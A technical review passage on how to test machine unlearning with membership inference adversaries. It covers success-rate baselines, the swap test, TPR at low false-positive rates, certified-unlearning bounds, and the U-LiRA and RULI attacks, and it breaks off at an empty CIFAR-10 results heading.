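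These results mean that a change in a model's answers can reveal which record caused it. They cannot mean that the unlearning failed, because a retrained model is what unlearning tries to imitate. The leak is still a privacy problem. For example, if a model's training set consists of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in it reveals their diagnosis. Better unlearning would not help, but restricting the model's output to its chosen label made the attack fail, and differential privacy also blocked it.

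The more recent attack by Fu and colleagues shows how such a comparison could mislead a tester who used it to grade unlearning algorithms. The attack sorts samples into unlearned, retained and unseen, so chance accuracy is about 33%. On Tiny ImageNet it classified 92.5% of samples correctly when the unlearning method was retraining, 95.6% with sharding and 82.9% with gradient ascent. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 80.0%, 82.3% and 74.9%. A tester who favored algorithms that made the attack less accurate would conclude that gradient ascent unlearns better than retraining. The pattern has exceptions. On CINIC-10, for example, a method based on pruning was easier to attack than retraining. Fu and colleagues suggest that inexact methods leave some of the forget set's influence in place, so some unlearned samples change no more than retained ones do. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that did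 nothing would make unlearned samples impossible to tell from retained ones.

### Which restriction does what

Naderloui and colleagues leave out the original model for a practical reason: a company normally releases only the final version once unlearning is complete. This is often true, but not always. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that a customer of an online service can query a model at any time and store the answers, and Fu and colleagues note that some commercial platforms support several versions of a model. A company that has published a model's weights also cannot recall downloaded copies. Someone with a copy of the original can attack it directly to learn about the forgotten data, without needing the unlearned model.

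The practical reason also fits Naderloui and colleagues' privacy games better than it fits Game 3. They describe the attacker in Game 2 as an outsider with access to the final model. The evaluator in Game 3 is an honest model trainer, who already has the original model and could easily compare it with the final one. The better reason to leave out this comparison is that it would reward an algorithm for hiding its starting point, when the evaluator wants to know whether the result behaves like a retrained model.

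Letting the adversary see the weights would cause the same problem. One method that Naderloui and colleagues test sets a network's smallest weights to zero before training it further on the retain set. An adversary that could see the weights might recognise such a model by counting zeros, regardless of what the model had forgotten.

But a test that ignores the weights misses some real traces of deleted data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example has a feature that no other example has. If training starts with all weights at zero, the weight for that feature becomes non-zero only if the model trained on that example. Suppose an unlearning algorithm reduces the weight for a deleted example's feature to 0.0004. A service that rounds its answers to two decimal places will return 0.00 for that example, as it would for a retrained model, but anyone who can read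 the weights will see that the model once trained on it. A company that publishes its weights therefore needs a white-box test as well.

Leaving out the original model also makes some failures harder to detect. Suppose a company receives a deletion request and does nothing. A customer who stored the old answers can see that none of them have changed. An adversary with only the current model has to judge from its confidence in the sample that should have been deleted, which provides almost no evidence if the model barely memorised that sample.

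An adversary with access to only one model could still query it more than once. Suppose an unlearning algorithm gives each of 50 unlearned photographs a score with exactly the right distribution, but in any one run makes all 50 scores high or all 50 low, whereas the scores in retrained models vary independently. Seeing one score would not help the adversary tell the two kinds of model apart, but seeing all 50 from the same model would let it guess correctly almost always. Game 3 misses this pattern because it returns one output per round. A tester could allow more queries without giving the adversary a second model, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues do when their auditor examines many batches of data with one unlearned model.

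Even though the adversary sees only one model's outputs, the tester must still train other models, because the adversary needs both unlearned and retrained shadow models. Naderloui and colleagues write that querying only the final unlearned model is not enough to measure efficacy.

### The case for a strong adversary

Brimhall and colleagues give the adversary the full training set and knowledge of the unlearning algorithm, though they acknowledge that a real adversary may not have either. They do this because security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret keys. An algorithm that withstands the strongest adversary also withstands every weaker one, so nobody has to predict what future attackers will know. The adversary also chooses the forget set, which could happen in practice because, under the GDPR, the people who request deletion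 decide what they want deleted, and one of them could be the attacker.

This is a good argument for taking a pass seriously. It doesn't work in reverse, since an algorithm that loses to an adversary with the original model may still be safe against one without it. And a pass is very hard to achieve. Brimhall and colleagues consider a model that adds enough noise to its answers to pass the black-box game without any unlearning step. The adversary is free to put the entire training set in the forget set, in which case the retrained model has learned nothing. The unlearned model would have to be indistinguishable from that useless model, and since it is the same as the original, the original would have to be useless too. (The result covers noise added to a model's answers, and not necessarily noise added during training.)

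Sarmasarkar and colleagues keep much of the adversary's strength without rewarding it for recognising the original model. Their auditor has the starting weights and the data order, but not the original model or the random noise the algorithms add during a run. The two certified algorithms they discuss keep their guarantees against this auditor, because the proofs rely only on that hidden noise.

The auditor also has to identify the unlearned batches, rather than tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. The starting weights and the data order don't depend on which batches were unlearned. If the company always retrains with seed 0, it gets the same model in every case, so the auditor can only guess. The auditor can rerun the algorithm as often as it likes, but this helps only if the result depends on the forgotten data.

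## What the 50% baseline means

Naderloui and colleagues put the baseline for Game 3 at 50%, the success rate of random guessing. The proof is short. Suppose that everything the adversary sees has the same distribution on heads as on tails, and let p be the probability that it guesses heads. Nothing it sees depends on the coin, so p is the same whichever way the coin landed, and

success rate = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

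An adversary that always guesses heads has p = 1, and one that tosses its own coin has p = ½. A cleverer strategy can only change p, which cancels out of the probability of guessing correctly.

The proof holds only if the coin is fair. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, an adversary could win 60% of rounds by always guessing heads. Naderloui and colleagues therefore evaluate on equal numbers of unlearned and other samples.

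### Success rate and advantage

The true-positive rate, or TPR, is the share of heads rounds in which the adversary guesses heads. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of tails rounds in which it wrongly does the same. The advantage is the difference between them, as in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey. With a fair coin,

success rate = ½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR) = ½ + advantage/2

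and so the advantage is twice the success rate minus one. An adversary that guesses heads in 70% of heads rounds and 40% of tails rounds has an advantage of 0.3 and wins 65% of the time.

A success rate well below 50% is also evidence of a difference between the models. An adversary that wins only 30% of rounds could reverse every guess and win 70%. This can easily happen with unlearning. Suppose the adversary expects unlearned samples to keep some of the extra confidence that came from training, and guesses heads when the confidence is high. If the algorithm lowers the model's confidence on those samples too much, they will have the lowest confidence of all, and the adversary will guess wrong more often than right.

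Tu and colleagues take the absolute value of the advantage for this reason. *DUSK* (2025), which tests unlearning in language models, keeps the sign of its leakage score because the sign shows whether the model unlearned too little or too much. A tester who plans to count low scores as evidence should decide this before playing, since counting both high and low scores makes a chance result more likely to look like a leak.

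### Why retraining can miss 50%

The proof averages over all the challenger's random choices, including which samples go into the forget set. Most tests use one fixed split of the data, and on a single split an adversary's success rate can differ from 50% even against a retrained model.

Tu and colleagues give a small example with six data points, A to F. Three are in the forget set, and the other three are in a test set that no model trains on. An attack queries a retrained model and estimates the probability that each point was in the forget set:

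A 0.7, B 0.4, C 0.3, D 0.1, E 0.6, F 0.8

The adversary guesses "forget set" for every point at 0.5 or above, so it picks A, E and F. If the forget set is A, B and C, only the guesses for A and D are right, and the adversary scores 33%. If the forget set is D, E and F, the guesses for B, C, E and F are right, and it scores 67%. The retrained model is the same in both cases because it trained on none of the six points. A tester who used only the second split would therefore report a 67% success rate against perfect unlearning.

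With thousands of samples, the random split matters less. When Tu and colleagues attacked retrained CIFAR-10 models, the AUC was between 0.508 and 0.521, where 0.5 is chance. But a retrained model can miss the baseline for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining sometimes looked worse than other unlearning methods under a membership inference attack. They attribute this to training the attack on shadow models unlearned by retraining, then applying it unchanged to the other methods. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that if the forget set comes from a different distribution than the rest of the data, a high AUC may reflect that difference and not the unlearning.

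The usual remedy is to attack a retrained model as well. According to Chen and colleagues, most unlearning papers judge a method by the gap between an attack's accuracy on the unlearned model and on the retrained one. Tu and colleagues use their example to show that this comparison can fail too. They imagine two faulty algorithms, one that raises the attack's estimate for each point in the forget set by 0.1 and a worse one that raises it by 0.2.

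| Unlearning method | Success, forget set A, B, C | Success, forget set D, E, F | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 33% | 67% | 0 |
| Raises estimates by 0.1 | 50% | 67% | 1/6 |
| Raises estimates by 0.2 | 67% | 67% | 1/3 |

When the forget set is D, E and F, all three methods score 67%, and subtracting the retrained model's score gives zero. E and F were already above the cut-off, and D stays below it. The average over both splits ranks the methods correctly.

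However, this failure depends on the cut-off. The AUC uses the whole ranking, and on the same split it rises from 0.56 for retraining to 0.61 and 0.72 for the faulty algorithms. Comparing AUCs, as *DUSK* does, is therefore safer than comparing accuracies. The result still depends on the choice of attack, and Chen and colleagues found that changing the attack could reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods, SalUn and SFR-on.

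### The swap test

Tu and colleagues designed their "unlearning sample inference game" so that an adversary does exactly as well as chance against a retrained model. The game randomly splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set the same size as the forget set. A coin flip determines whether the adversary receives samples from the forget set or the test set. The adversary has the unlearned model and can draw as many samples as it likes, all from the same set, before guessing which set they came from. The tester can make sensitive samples more likely to be drawn.

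The advantage is an average over all possible splits. An algorithm's quality is one minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve. Retraining has a quality of 1, because an adversary loses as much when the forget set and the test set are swapped as it gains on the original split.

Nobody can train a model for every possible split. The swap test uses a single pair:

swap advantage = |advantage on a split + advantage on its mirror image| / 2

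The last column of the table above is a swap test. It requires two original models and two unlearning runs, and it keeps the guarantee that retraining gives every adversary zero advantage.

Two splits chosen independently at random would not preserve the 50% baseline. Suppose photograph 17 is in the forget set in both splits and photograph 52 is in the test set in both. An adversary could keep a list with the entries "17: forget" and "52: test", and draw samples until one on the list came up. It would win every round against any unlearning method, including retraining, without looking at the model. Tu and colleagues prove that such an adversary exists for any two splits whose overlaps are not too small. The list is useless against a mirror-image pair because every forget sample in one split is a test sample in the other. A real adversary would not start with such a list, but Tu and colleagues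 worry that an attack trained and evaluated on a few splits could learn one.

In the swap test on CIFAR-10, with a forget set of 10% of the training data and no differential privacy, the quality scores were 0.993 for retraining, 0.888 for selective synaptic dampening (SSD) and 0.587 for no unlearning. These correspond to success rates of about 50.4%, 55.6% and 70.7%. Retraining or fine-tuning only the network's last layer scored about the same as no unlearning.

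Retraining scores slightly below 1 because the researchers trained a limited number of models, and the absolute value turns any leftover error into a positive advantage. The model with no unlearning applied still contained everything it had learned from the forget set, yet the best of several attacks won only 71% of the time. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to the attacks, which they call weak because each one judges a single sample on its own. Another likely reason is that the model barely memorised many of the samples, which left little trace for any attack to find. The scale for this experiment therefore runs from 0.587 for doing nothing to 0.993 for retraining, and SSD is about three quarters of the way up.

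SSD's score may also be too high. Tu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.756 for an attack on SSD in the same setting. With an AUC that high, some cut-off must give an advantage of at least 0.30, but SSD's quality score implies an advantage of only 0.112. Doing nothing even looked better by AUC (0.620) than every unlearning method except retraining. A quality score based only on the attacks a tester tried is an upper limit on the true quality, and here a different cut-off would probably have lowered SSD's score considerably.

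### How many rounds the tester needs

Suppose an adversary wins 212 rounds out of 400, or 53%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

for a success rate s and n independent rounds. Near 50% this is 0.5/√n, or 2.5 percentage points for 400 rounds. A score of 53% is then only 1.2 standard errors above chance, and an adversary that guessed blindly would do at least as well about one time in eight.

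A one-sided 95% margin of 2 percentage points requires 1.645 × 0.5/√n = 0.02, so n is about 1,700 rounds. With that many rounds, a tester who reports a leak only above 52% will wrongly report one in a perfect algorithm about 5% of the time. But if the adversary's true success rate is exactly 52%, the tester will miss the leak half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 3,900 rounds.

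These figures assume a new sample in every round. With 50 unlearned and 50 held-out photographs, a tester can play 10,000 rounds, but the photographs will repeat and the adversary's answers will stay the same. The score will be very precise for those 100 photographs, yet still have a standard error of about 5 points as an estimate for photographs in general. With the 500 samples in Naderloui and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet experiment, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Another training run would also produce a different unlearned model, so Tu and colleagues average over three models for each split.

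Many researchers report sampling error with a bootstrap. They resample the original set with replacement many times, recomputing the score each time to see how much it varies. *UNO* (2025), on unlearning in image generators, gives 95% bootstrap intervals for the adversary's advantage. *SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the bootstrap to an adversary-free estimate of how much of the forget set resembles data the model never saw. Resampling the data doesn't capture the variation between training runs.

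Trying several adversaries and reporting the best one can also mislead. If a tester checks 20 independent adversaries at the 5% level and all of them guess blindly, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 64%. The tester can avoid this by choosing the best adversary on one set of rounds and scoring it on another.

### Leaks that an average hides

Suppose an adversary can identify 1% of the unlearned samples with certainty, and the unlearned model behaves exactly like a retrained model on the other 99%. The best adversary guesses heads for the samples it recognises and tails for everything else. Its TPR is 1% and its FPR is zero, so its advantage is 0.01 and its success rate is 50.5%. A tester would need about 62,000 rounds to detect this reliably. If a company unlearned a million people's records, the model would expose 10,000 of those people.

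*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar comparison to argue against judging attacks by their average accuracy. One attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Another is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach of privacy and the second is practically useless.

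"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" reports an example from an attack by Yeom and colleagues, which guesses that a sample was in the training set if the model's error on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of samples with the lowest error, which it rated most likely to be training data. On the 1% with the highest error, it was always right. Its average was above 50% because it could reliably recognise samples that were not in the training set.

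Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR instead. To compute TPR at 1% FPR, the tester has the adversary score each sample, sets the cut-off so that only 1% of the samples that were never unlearned score above it, and finds the share of unlearned samples that also score above it. Blind guessing gives a TPR of 1%. Two attacks that look equal on average can differ greatly on this measure. For example, *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks on CIFAR-10 that both have an AUC of about 0.81, but one finds far more training samples at very low FPRs.

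Naderloui and colleagues use a 1% FPR, but even that is too high to show the leak in the example clearly. At that rate, the adversary flags the 1% of unlearned samples it recognises and a random 1% of the others, so its TPR is about 2%, compared with 1% for blind guessing. At 0.1% FPR, its TPR is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate for blind guessing. Carlini and colleagues suggest an FPR of 0.1% or less.

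A low FPR matters because deleted records are usually rare. Suppose an outsider checks 100,000 people, of whom 100 had their data unlearned, using an attack with a TPR of 20% at 1% FPR. The attack correctly flags 20 people and wrongly flags 999, so about 98% of the people it flags had no data unlearned.

Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. With 250 samples that were never unlearned, two or three of them determine the cut-off for 1% FPR. One of the *UNO* experiments has 50 samples on each side, so the measured FPR can only be a multiple of 2%, never 1%. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that estimating these rates well would require training too many models if the standard membership game were followed exactly. Testers therefore usually play many rounds with each model.

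### The ceiling that a certificate sets

Certified unlearning, also called certified removal, requires the unlearned and retrained models to satisfy a bound called (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which limits how well any adversary can tell them apart.

To see how, take the set of outcomes on which the adversary guesses heads. Its probability is the TPR for the unlearned model and the FPR for the retrained one. Let FNR, the false-negative rate, be 1 − TPR. The bound then gives

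1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying it to the outcomes on which the adversary guesses tails gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × FNR + δ

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives FPR + FNR ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). Since the success rate is 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2,

success rate ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest possible success rate | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
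|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.24 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.99 | 99.3% |

With ε = 1, an adversary may win nearly three quarters of its rounds, but it can rarely be confident about any one sample. δ allows rare exceptions. With ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, the maximum success rate is 50.5%, the same as in the example where the model reveals 1% of the unlearned samples. With δ = 0, no finite ε permits that leak, because e^ε times an FPR of zero is still zero.

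The ceiling applies to Game 3 if samples are assigned at random and a retrained model answers when the coin lands tails. In Tu and colleagues' game, the same unlearned model answers for both kinds of sample, and they prove only that the advantage is at most twice the figure in the table. The limit doubles because the model may differ from a retrained one on the forget samples and, in the opposite direction, on the test samples. Once ε exceeds about 1.1, the doubled limit is above the largest possible advantage, so it rules nothing out.

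Real adversaries often achieve an advantage far below the limit. Tu and colleagues tested Guo and colleagues' certified method on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. At ε = 0.3, the doubled limit on the advantage is about 0.30, but they measured an advantage of 0.003, compared with 0.002 for retraining.

### From a score to a lower bound on ε

The same inequalities work in the other direction. If an adversary achieves certain error rates, any ε too small to permit them must be wrong. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use this in the simpler of their audits, where ε must be at least the larger of

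ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR] and ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR]

With δ = 0, an adversary with a TPR of 20% at 1% FPR has a success rate of 59.5% and gives a bound of ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. An adversary with the same success rate but with errors split evenly between heads and tails gives a bound of only 0.38. A few confident identifications are therefore much stronger evidence that the models differ than many guesses that are slightly better than chance.

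Measured error rates are uncertain, so the auditor calculates the bound from the highest rates statistically compatible with the results. If the 1% and 20% came from 1,000 rounds on each side, the FPR could plausibly be as high as 1.8% and the FNR about 82.5%, which lowers the bound from 3.0 to about 2.3. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that with only ten runs, the bound is zero even if there are no errors. Five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true error rate of 52%. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs, and a perfect record on 200,000 test points gives a bound of about 10.2.

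Their main audit gets more from each run by asking many questions at once. For the algorithms without guarantees on CIFAR-100, it works as follows:

1. The auditor sets aside 4,500 images. In each run, the challenger trains on a random half of them, together with the retain set, and then unlearns that half.
2. The auditor has already fitted a distribution to each image's score in 50 practice runs. It uses these to label 1,500 images as unlearned and 1,500 as never used, and abstains on the rest.
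3. It counts its correct answers. Blind guessing would get about 1,500 of the 3,000 right.
4. It averages the count over ten runs and finds the largest ε for which an average that high would have a probability of at most 5%.
5. It divides this ε by two. The audit compares models with different forget sets, and if each is within ε of the retrained model, they can be up to 2ε apart.

The largest bound was 142.5, for Zhang and colleagues' method with a small amount of noise. Ten times as much noise reduced it to 0.20, but the model's test accuracy fell from 51% to 19%.

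A rough calculation from the paper's formula suggests that the auditor reached the bound of 142.5 by answering only a little over 70% of its 3,000 questions correctly. On a single question, that success rate would give a bound of about 0.9. The bound for all 3,000 is much larger because certified unlearning requires indistinguishability for the whole forget set at once, and small leaks from thousands of images add up.

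The results for certified algorithms need more caution. One of them had bounds near zero even when its target ε was 100,000, which is too loose to guarantee anything. The auditor used six batches of 750 images for this test instead of 4,500 single images, because the noise made single images too hard to judge. There are only 20 ways to choose three of six batches, and by the paper's formula, even a perfect record over the 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2. The near-zero result shows that this auditor found no leak, but even a leak with an ε of 10 or 1,000 could not have produced a bound much larger than 3.

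Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested their audits on convex problems, where the algorithms are easier to analyse, to see how much the audits miss. For one mechanism, the simpler audit gave a lower bound of 0.39 when the certified ε was 1, and 2.5 when it was 10. An audit can therefore disprove a claimed ε but cannot confirm one. The main audit also assumes that δ is zero, while certificates based on Gaussian noise allow a small positive δ, so even a large bound does not strictly disprove such a certificate.

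## How the adversary is built and what it has found

The adversary is a program that takes a sample and a model's output and guesses "heads" or "tails". The rules allow any program, so the tester has to decide how it turns a confidence of 0.08, for example, into a guess, and a poor choice makes every unlearning algorithm look good.

### One rule for all samples, or one for each

Hayes and colleagues divide existing attacks into population attacks, which apply the same rule to every sample, and per-example attacks, which fit a separate rule to each one.

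Most unlearning papers had used population attacks. A typical one, by Kurmanji and colleagues, takes half the forget set and an equal number of test images, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups by the unlearned model's outputs. It then tests the classifier on the remaining images. Other population attacks set a single cut-off on the model's confidence, or measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

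A single rule works poorly because samples differ. Suppose that models give a plain photograph of a dog a confidence of 0.95 if they never trained on it and 0.80 if they unlearned it. For a blurred photograph the figures are 0.10 and 0.30, because the original model had memorised it and some of that memory survived. No single cut-off sorts all four scores correctly, but an adversary with a separate cut-off for each photograph can.

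Unlearning algorithms also tend to target average behavior. SCRUB, for example, stops when the model's accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on similar images it never trained on. This helps remove the group differences that a population attack relies on, but the model's outputs on individual images may still be far from those of a retrained model.

### U-LiRA, the forerunner

Hayes and colleagues built a per-example attack called U-LiRA. It adapts the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues designed for ordinary membership inference. LiRA compares models trained on a sample with models not trained on it. U-LiRA replaces the first group with models that trained on the sample and then unlearned it.

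Both attacks convert the model's confidence p in the correct label into a score:

score = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit function converts a confidence of 0.5 to 0, 0.08 to −2.44 and 0.99 to 4.60. Confidences cluster near 0 and 1, and this conversion spreads them into something closer to a bell curve. For each sample, U-LiRA fits one bell curve to the scores from shadow models that unlearned it and another to the scores from shadow models that never trained on it. It then guesses that the model under test belongs to the group whose curve is higher at that model's score.

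The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio. If the two curves are correct, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other use of the score can achieve a higher true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate. The attack's accuracy therefore depends on how well the shadow models estimate the curves. *WARP* describes U-LiRA as an adaptive attack because its shadow models use the same unlearning algorithm and settings as the model under test. An attacker who had to guess the settings would do worse.

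Hayes and colleagues ran each unlearning algorithm 40 times on each of their 256 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each time with a different random forget set of 200 images from one class. They used half of the resulting 10,240 unlearned models per algorithm as shadow models and the other half as targets. After discarding runs in which the algorithm had failed by its own criteria, they had at least 128 shadow models of each kind for every image in the class.

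Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack did about equally well. After unlearning with SCRUB or with a method that encourages sparse weights, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, and U-LiRA's margin over random guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's. The population attack did worse even though it had the advantage of training on outputs from the model it was attacking. The unlearning algorithms ranked in a similar order under both attacks, however, so an attack that needs little compute may be good enough to choose between two algorithms even if it badly understates how much both leak.

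The results also vary widely around the averages. Every algorithm made some images in the forget set easier to identify than before unlearning. NegGrad+, which runs gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set at the same time, also made the attack more confident about nearly 70% of retained images. Chance also affects the outcome. For one image, the researchers built 100 target models that had unlearned it and differed only in the order in which they processed the data. U-LiRA guessed wrong on ten of them, although its average confidence was above 90%.

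Hayes and colleagues then tried the attack on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 they had written themselves, which consisted of random strings, invented private facts and false answers. They unlearned one of these three groups at a time and attacked the result with ten shadow models of each kind. When they unlearned by training further on the retained data, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at roughly 80% or above for the private facts and the false answers.

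The random strings behaved differently. After two passes of unlearning, their scores overlapped with those from models that had never seen them, and the attack's accuracy dropped sharply. But the scores kept falling, and after ten passes the attack was as accurate as it had been before unlearning. The researchers tried to prevent this by dropping each string from unlearning once its score fell below the average for models that had never trained on it. The scores of many dropped strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings. U-LiRA was still correct more than 75% of the time.

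One weakness of the U-LiRA attack is that it assumes scores follow a bell curve. In an artificial example, the unlearned models' scores had two separate peaks but almost the same mean and spread as the retrained models' scores, and U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%. Replacing the bell curves with a more flexible estimate raised it to nearly 80%. On a real CIFAR-10 image with lopsided scores, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. An unlearning algorithm could therefore pass the U-LiRA test by producing scores with an unusual distribution.

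### How RULI works

Naderloui and colleagues call their adversary RULI, for "Rectified Unlearning Evaluation Framework via Likelihood Inference". It keeps U-LiRA's likelihood ratio but uses the more flexible curves, adds a third group of shadow models and concentrates on samples that are hard to forget. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The tester fixes a set of target samples and divides it into three equal groups.
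2. The tester trains a shadow model on the first two groups together with other data, leaving the third group out.
3. The tester records the model's score for each target sample. Scores for the third group go into the collection called Out.
4. The tester unlearns the second group and records all the scores again. Scores for the second group now go into the collection Unlearned, and those for the third group into Held-out.
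5. The tester repeats this with many shadow models, rotating the groups so that every sample takes every role.
6. For each sample, the program fits a curve to each collection of scores.
7. The tester trains and unlearns the model under test, obtains its score for each target sample, and computes two likelihood ratios.

The first group, which matters less here, stays in the training data throughout. The tester uses its scores to check how unlearning affects retained samples.

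The curves in step 6 are kernel density estimates. The program places a small bump over each recorded score and averages the bumps, so the curve can have two peaks or a long tail if the scores do. The two ratios in step 7 are

efficacy ratio = height of the Unlearned curve / height of the Out curve

privacy ratio = height of the Unlearned curve / height of the Held-out curve

The score for the privacy ratio always comes from the unlearned model, while the score for the efficacy ratio comes from Game 3's test model, which uses the unlearned model only for unlearned samples. U-LiRA has only one ratio, which compares Unlearned with Out but takes every score from the unlearned model. Naderloui and colleagues regard this as a mistake because an unlearned model may also behave differently from a retrained one on samples that were never used in training.

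The Out scores come from shadow models that were trained on the forget set and have not yet unlearned it. The original model, which answers when the coin lands tails, is in the same state, so the attack uses the same shortcut as the game.

### A worked example

The white cat in snow from the earlier example had a confidence of 0.08, or a score of −2.44. Suppose the cat's recorded scores happen to follow three bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. The height of a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation d at a score s is

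height = e^(−(s − m)² / 2d²) / (d × √(2π))

| Collection (invented) | Mean score | Equivalent confidence | Height at −2.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | −2.6 | 0.07 | 0.642 |
| Out | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.0006 |
| Held-out | −2.3 | 0.09 | 0.647 |

The efficacy ratio is about 1,000. With a fair coin, the probability that the model unlearned the cat is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, or 99.9%, so the adversary confidently guesses "unlearned". The privacy ratio is 0.99, which gives a probability of 49.8%, so an adversary in the privacy game learns almost nothing from the same score.

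The figure of 1,000 is somewhat suspect. The score lies 3.7 standard deviations below the mean of the Out curve, and a set of 30 scores would almost never include one that far out, so the curve's height there depends on its assumed shape rather than on observed scores. The adversary would still be right to guess "unlearned", but it could not tell a ratio of 1,000 from one of 100. This matters for TPR at 1% FPR, which depends on ranking the most confident guesses correctly.

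### Choosing samples that are hard to forget

Naderloui and colleagues looked for highly memorised samples by running ordinary LiRA with 256 shadow models on 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They called an image vulnerable if the attack could identify it at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They found 627 vulnerable images, or 2.5% of the total. On 16,586 others, the attack did about as well as random guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes and fewer images of each, 2,583 images were vulnerable.

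They then unlearned different mixtures of images and measured privacy leakage. In the last column of the table below, the forget set contained 600 vulnerable and 600 protected images, and the adversary played only on the vulnerable ones. Security researchers call samples planted this way canaries. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by further training on the retain set.

| Unlearning method | TPR at 1% FPR, random images | Vulnerable images alone | Vulnerable images among protected ones |
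|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |
| GA+ | 7% | 6% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |

For three of the four methods, vulnerable images leaked most when the algorithm had to forget protected images at the same time. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that the cause is averaging. These algorithms process images in small batches and take one step for the whole batch, and that step may be too small for the image the model has memorised best. A trial supports this. When they grouped the forget set so that each batch contained images memorised to a similar degree, the attack's TPR at 1% FPR against SCRUB fell to 3% and its accuracy to 61%. The table comes from a single training and unlearning run for each setting, so small differences in it mean little.

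When the samples are hand-picked, the adversary could win without using the model. To check for this, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the unlearned canaries from the others by content alone. It was right 52.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100.

Vulnerability may also not be a stable property of an image. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated LiRA on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the random seed. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, two runs on average shared only half of the images that either flagged. All twelve runs flagged 367 (7.6%) of the 4,833 images that at least one run flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this share was 15.2%. Naderloui and colleagues used a single round of the attack at a rate between these two, so another round might have replaced many of their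 627 images.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because Jebreel and Sánchez also ranked all the images by vulnerability and found the ranking fairly steady. Of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in a given run, about 90% were still in the top 6%. The chosen images were therefore probably well memorised, even if they were not the most vulnerable. A tester who wants a steadier selection can take a larger share of the ranking or combine several runs.

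Another approach is to construct worst-case texts. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, test language models with deliberately mislabelled texts, such as a glowing film review labelled negative. A model that never trained on such a text is unlikely to give it the wrong label, so any trace of training is easy to see. With randomly chosen texts, a model can behave as though it had trained on a text because it trained on many similar ones. Their version of U-LiRA identified over 70% of the unlearned texts with an error rate below 0.1%. This is a much higher identification rate than RULI reports for images, but a model can only match the labels on these texts by memorising them, and real deletion requests would contain few such texts.

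### What the shadow models cost

The CIFAR experiments used 90 shadow models. Each target sample is in the Unlearned role in a third of them, which gives 30 scores for each of its curves.

For 1,200 target samples and 30 unlearned models per sample, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI costs about 36 times as much as training one shadow model, and U-LiRA about 270 times as much. Both figures fit a simple calculation in which an unlearning run costs a fifth of a training run. RULI unlearns once per trained model and U-LiRA about 40 times, so the totals are

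RULI: 30 × (1 + 0.2) = 36

U-LiRA: 30 × (1 + 40 × 0.2) = 270

The saving comes from unlearning many target samples at once, whereas U-LiRA covers a few at a time. But the calculation counts only 30 trained models. At the same rate, the 90 models in the experiments would take about 108 times as much compute as one model, which is still well below 270 times.

Sun and colleagues needed 41 minutes to train one shadow model of the same type on CIFAR-100, so training 90 would take about 62 hours on the same equipment, not counting any unlearning. Computing RULI's ratios from eight trained shadow models took less than six seconds.

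Some researchers use fewer shadow models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) runs U-LiRA with three unlearned and three retrained models, and reports accuracies between 68% and 98% for a dozen methods of forgetting a whole CIFAR-10 class. Three models are enough to reveal differences this large, but hardly enough to fit a separate curve for each image. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) proposes A-LiRA, an attack whose AUC was comparable to that of LiRA with 512 shadow models. A-LiRA also found more training samples at low false-positive rates and took much less time.

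### Results on CIFAR-10

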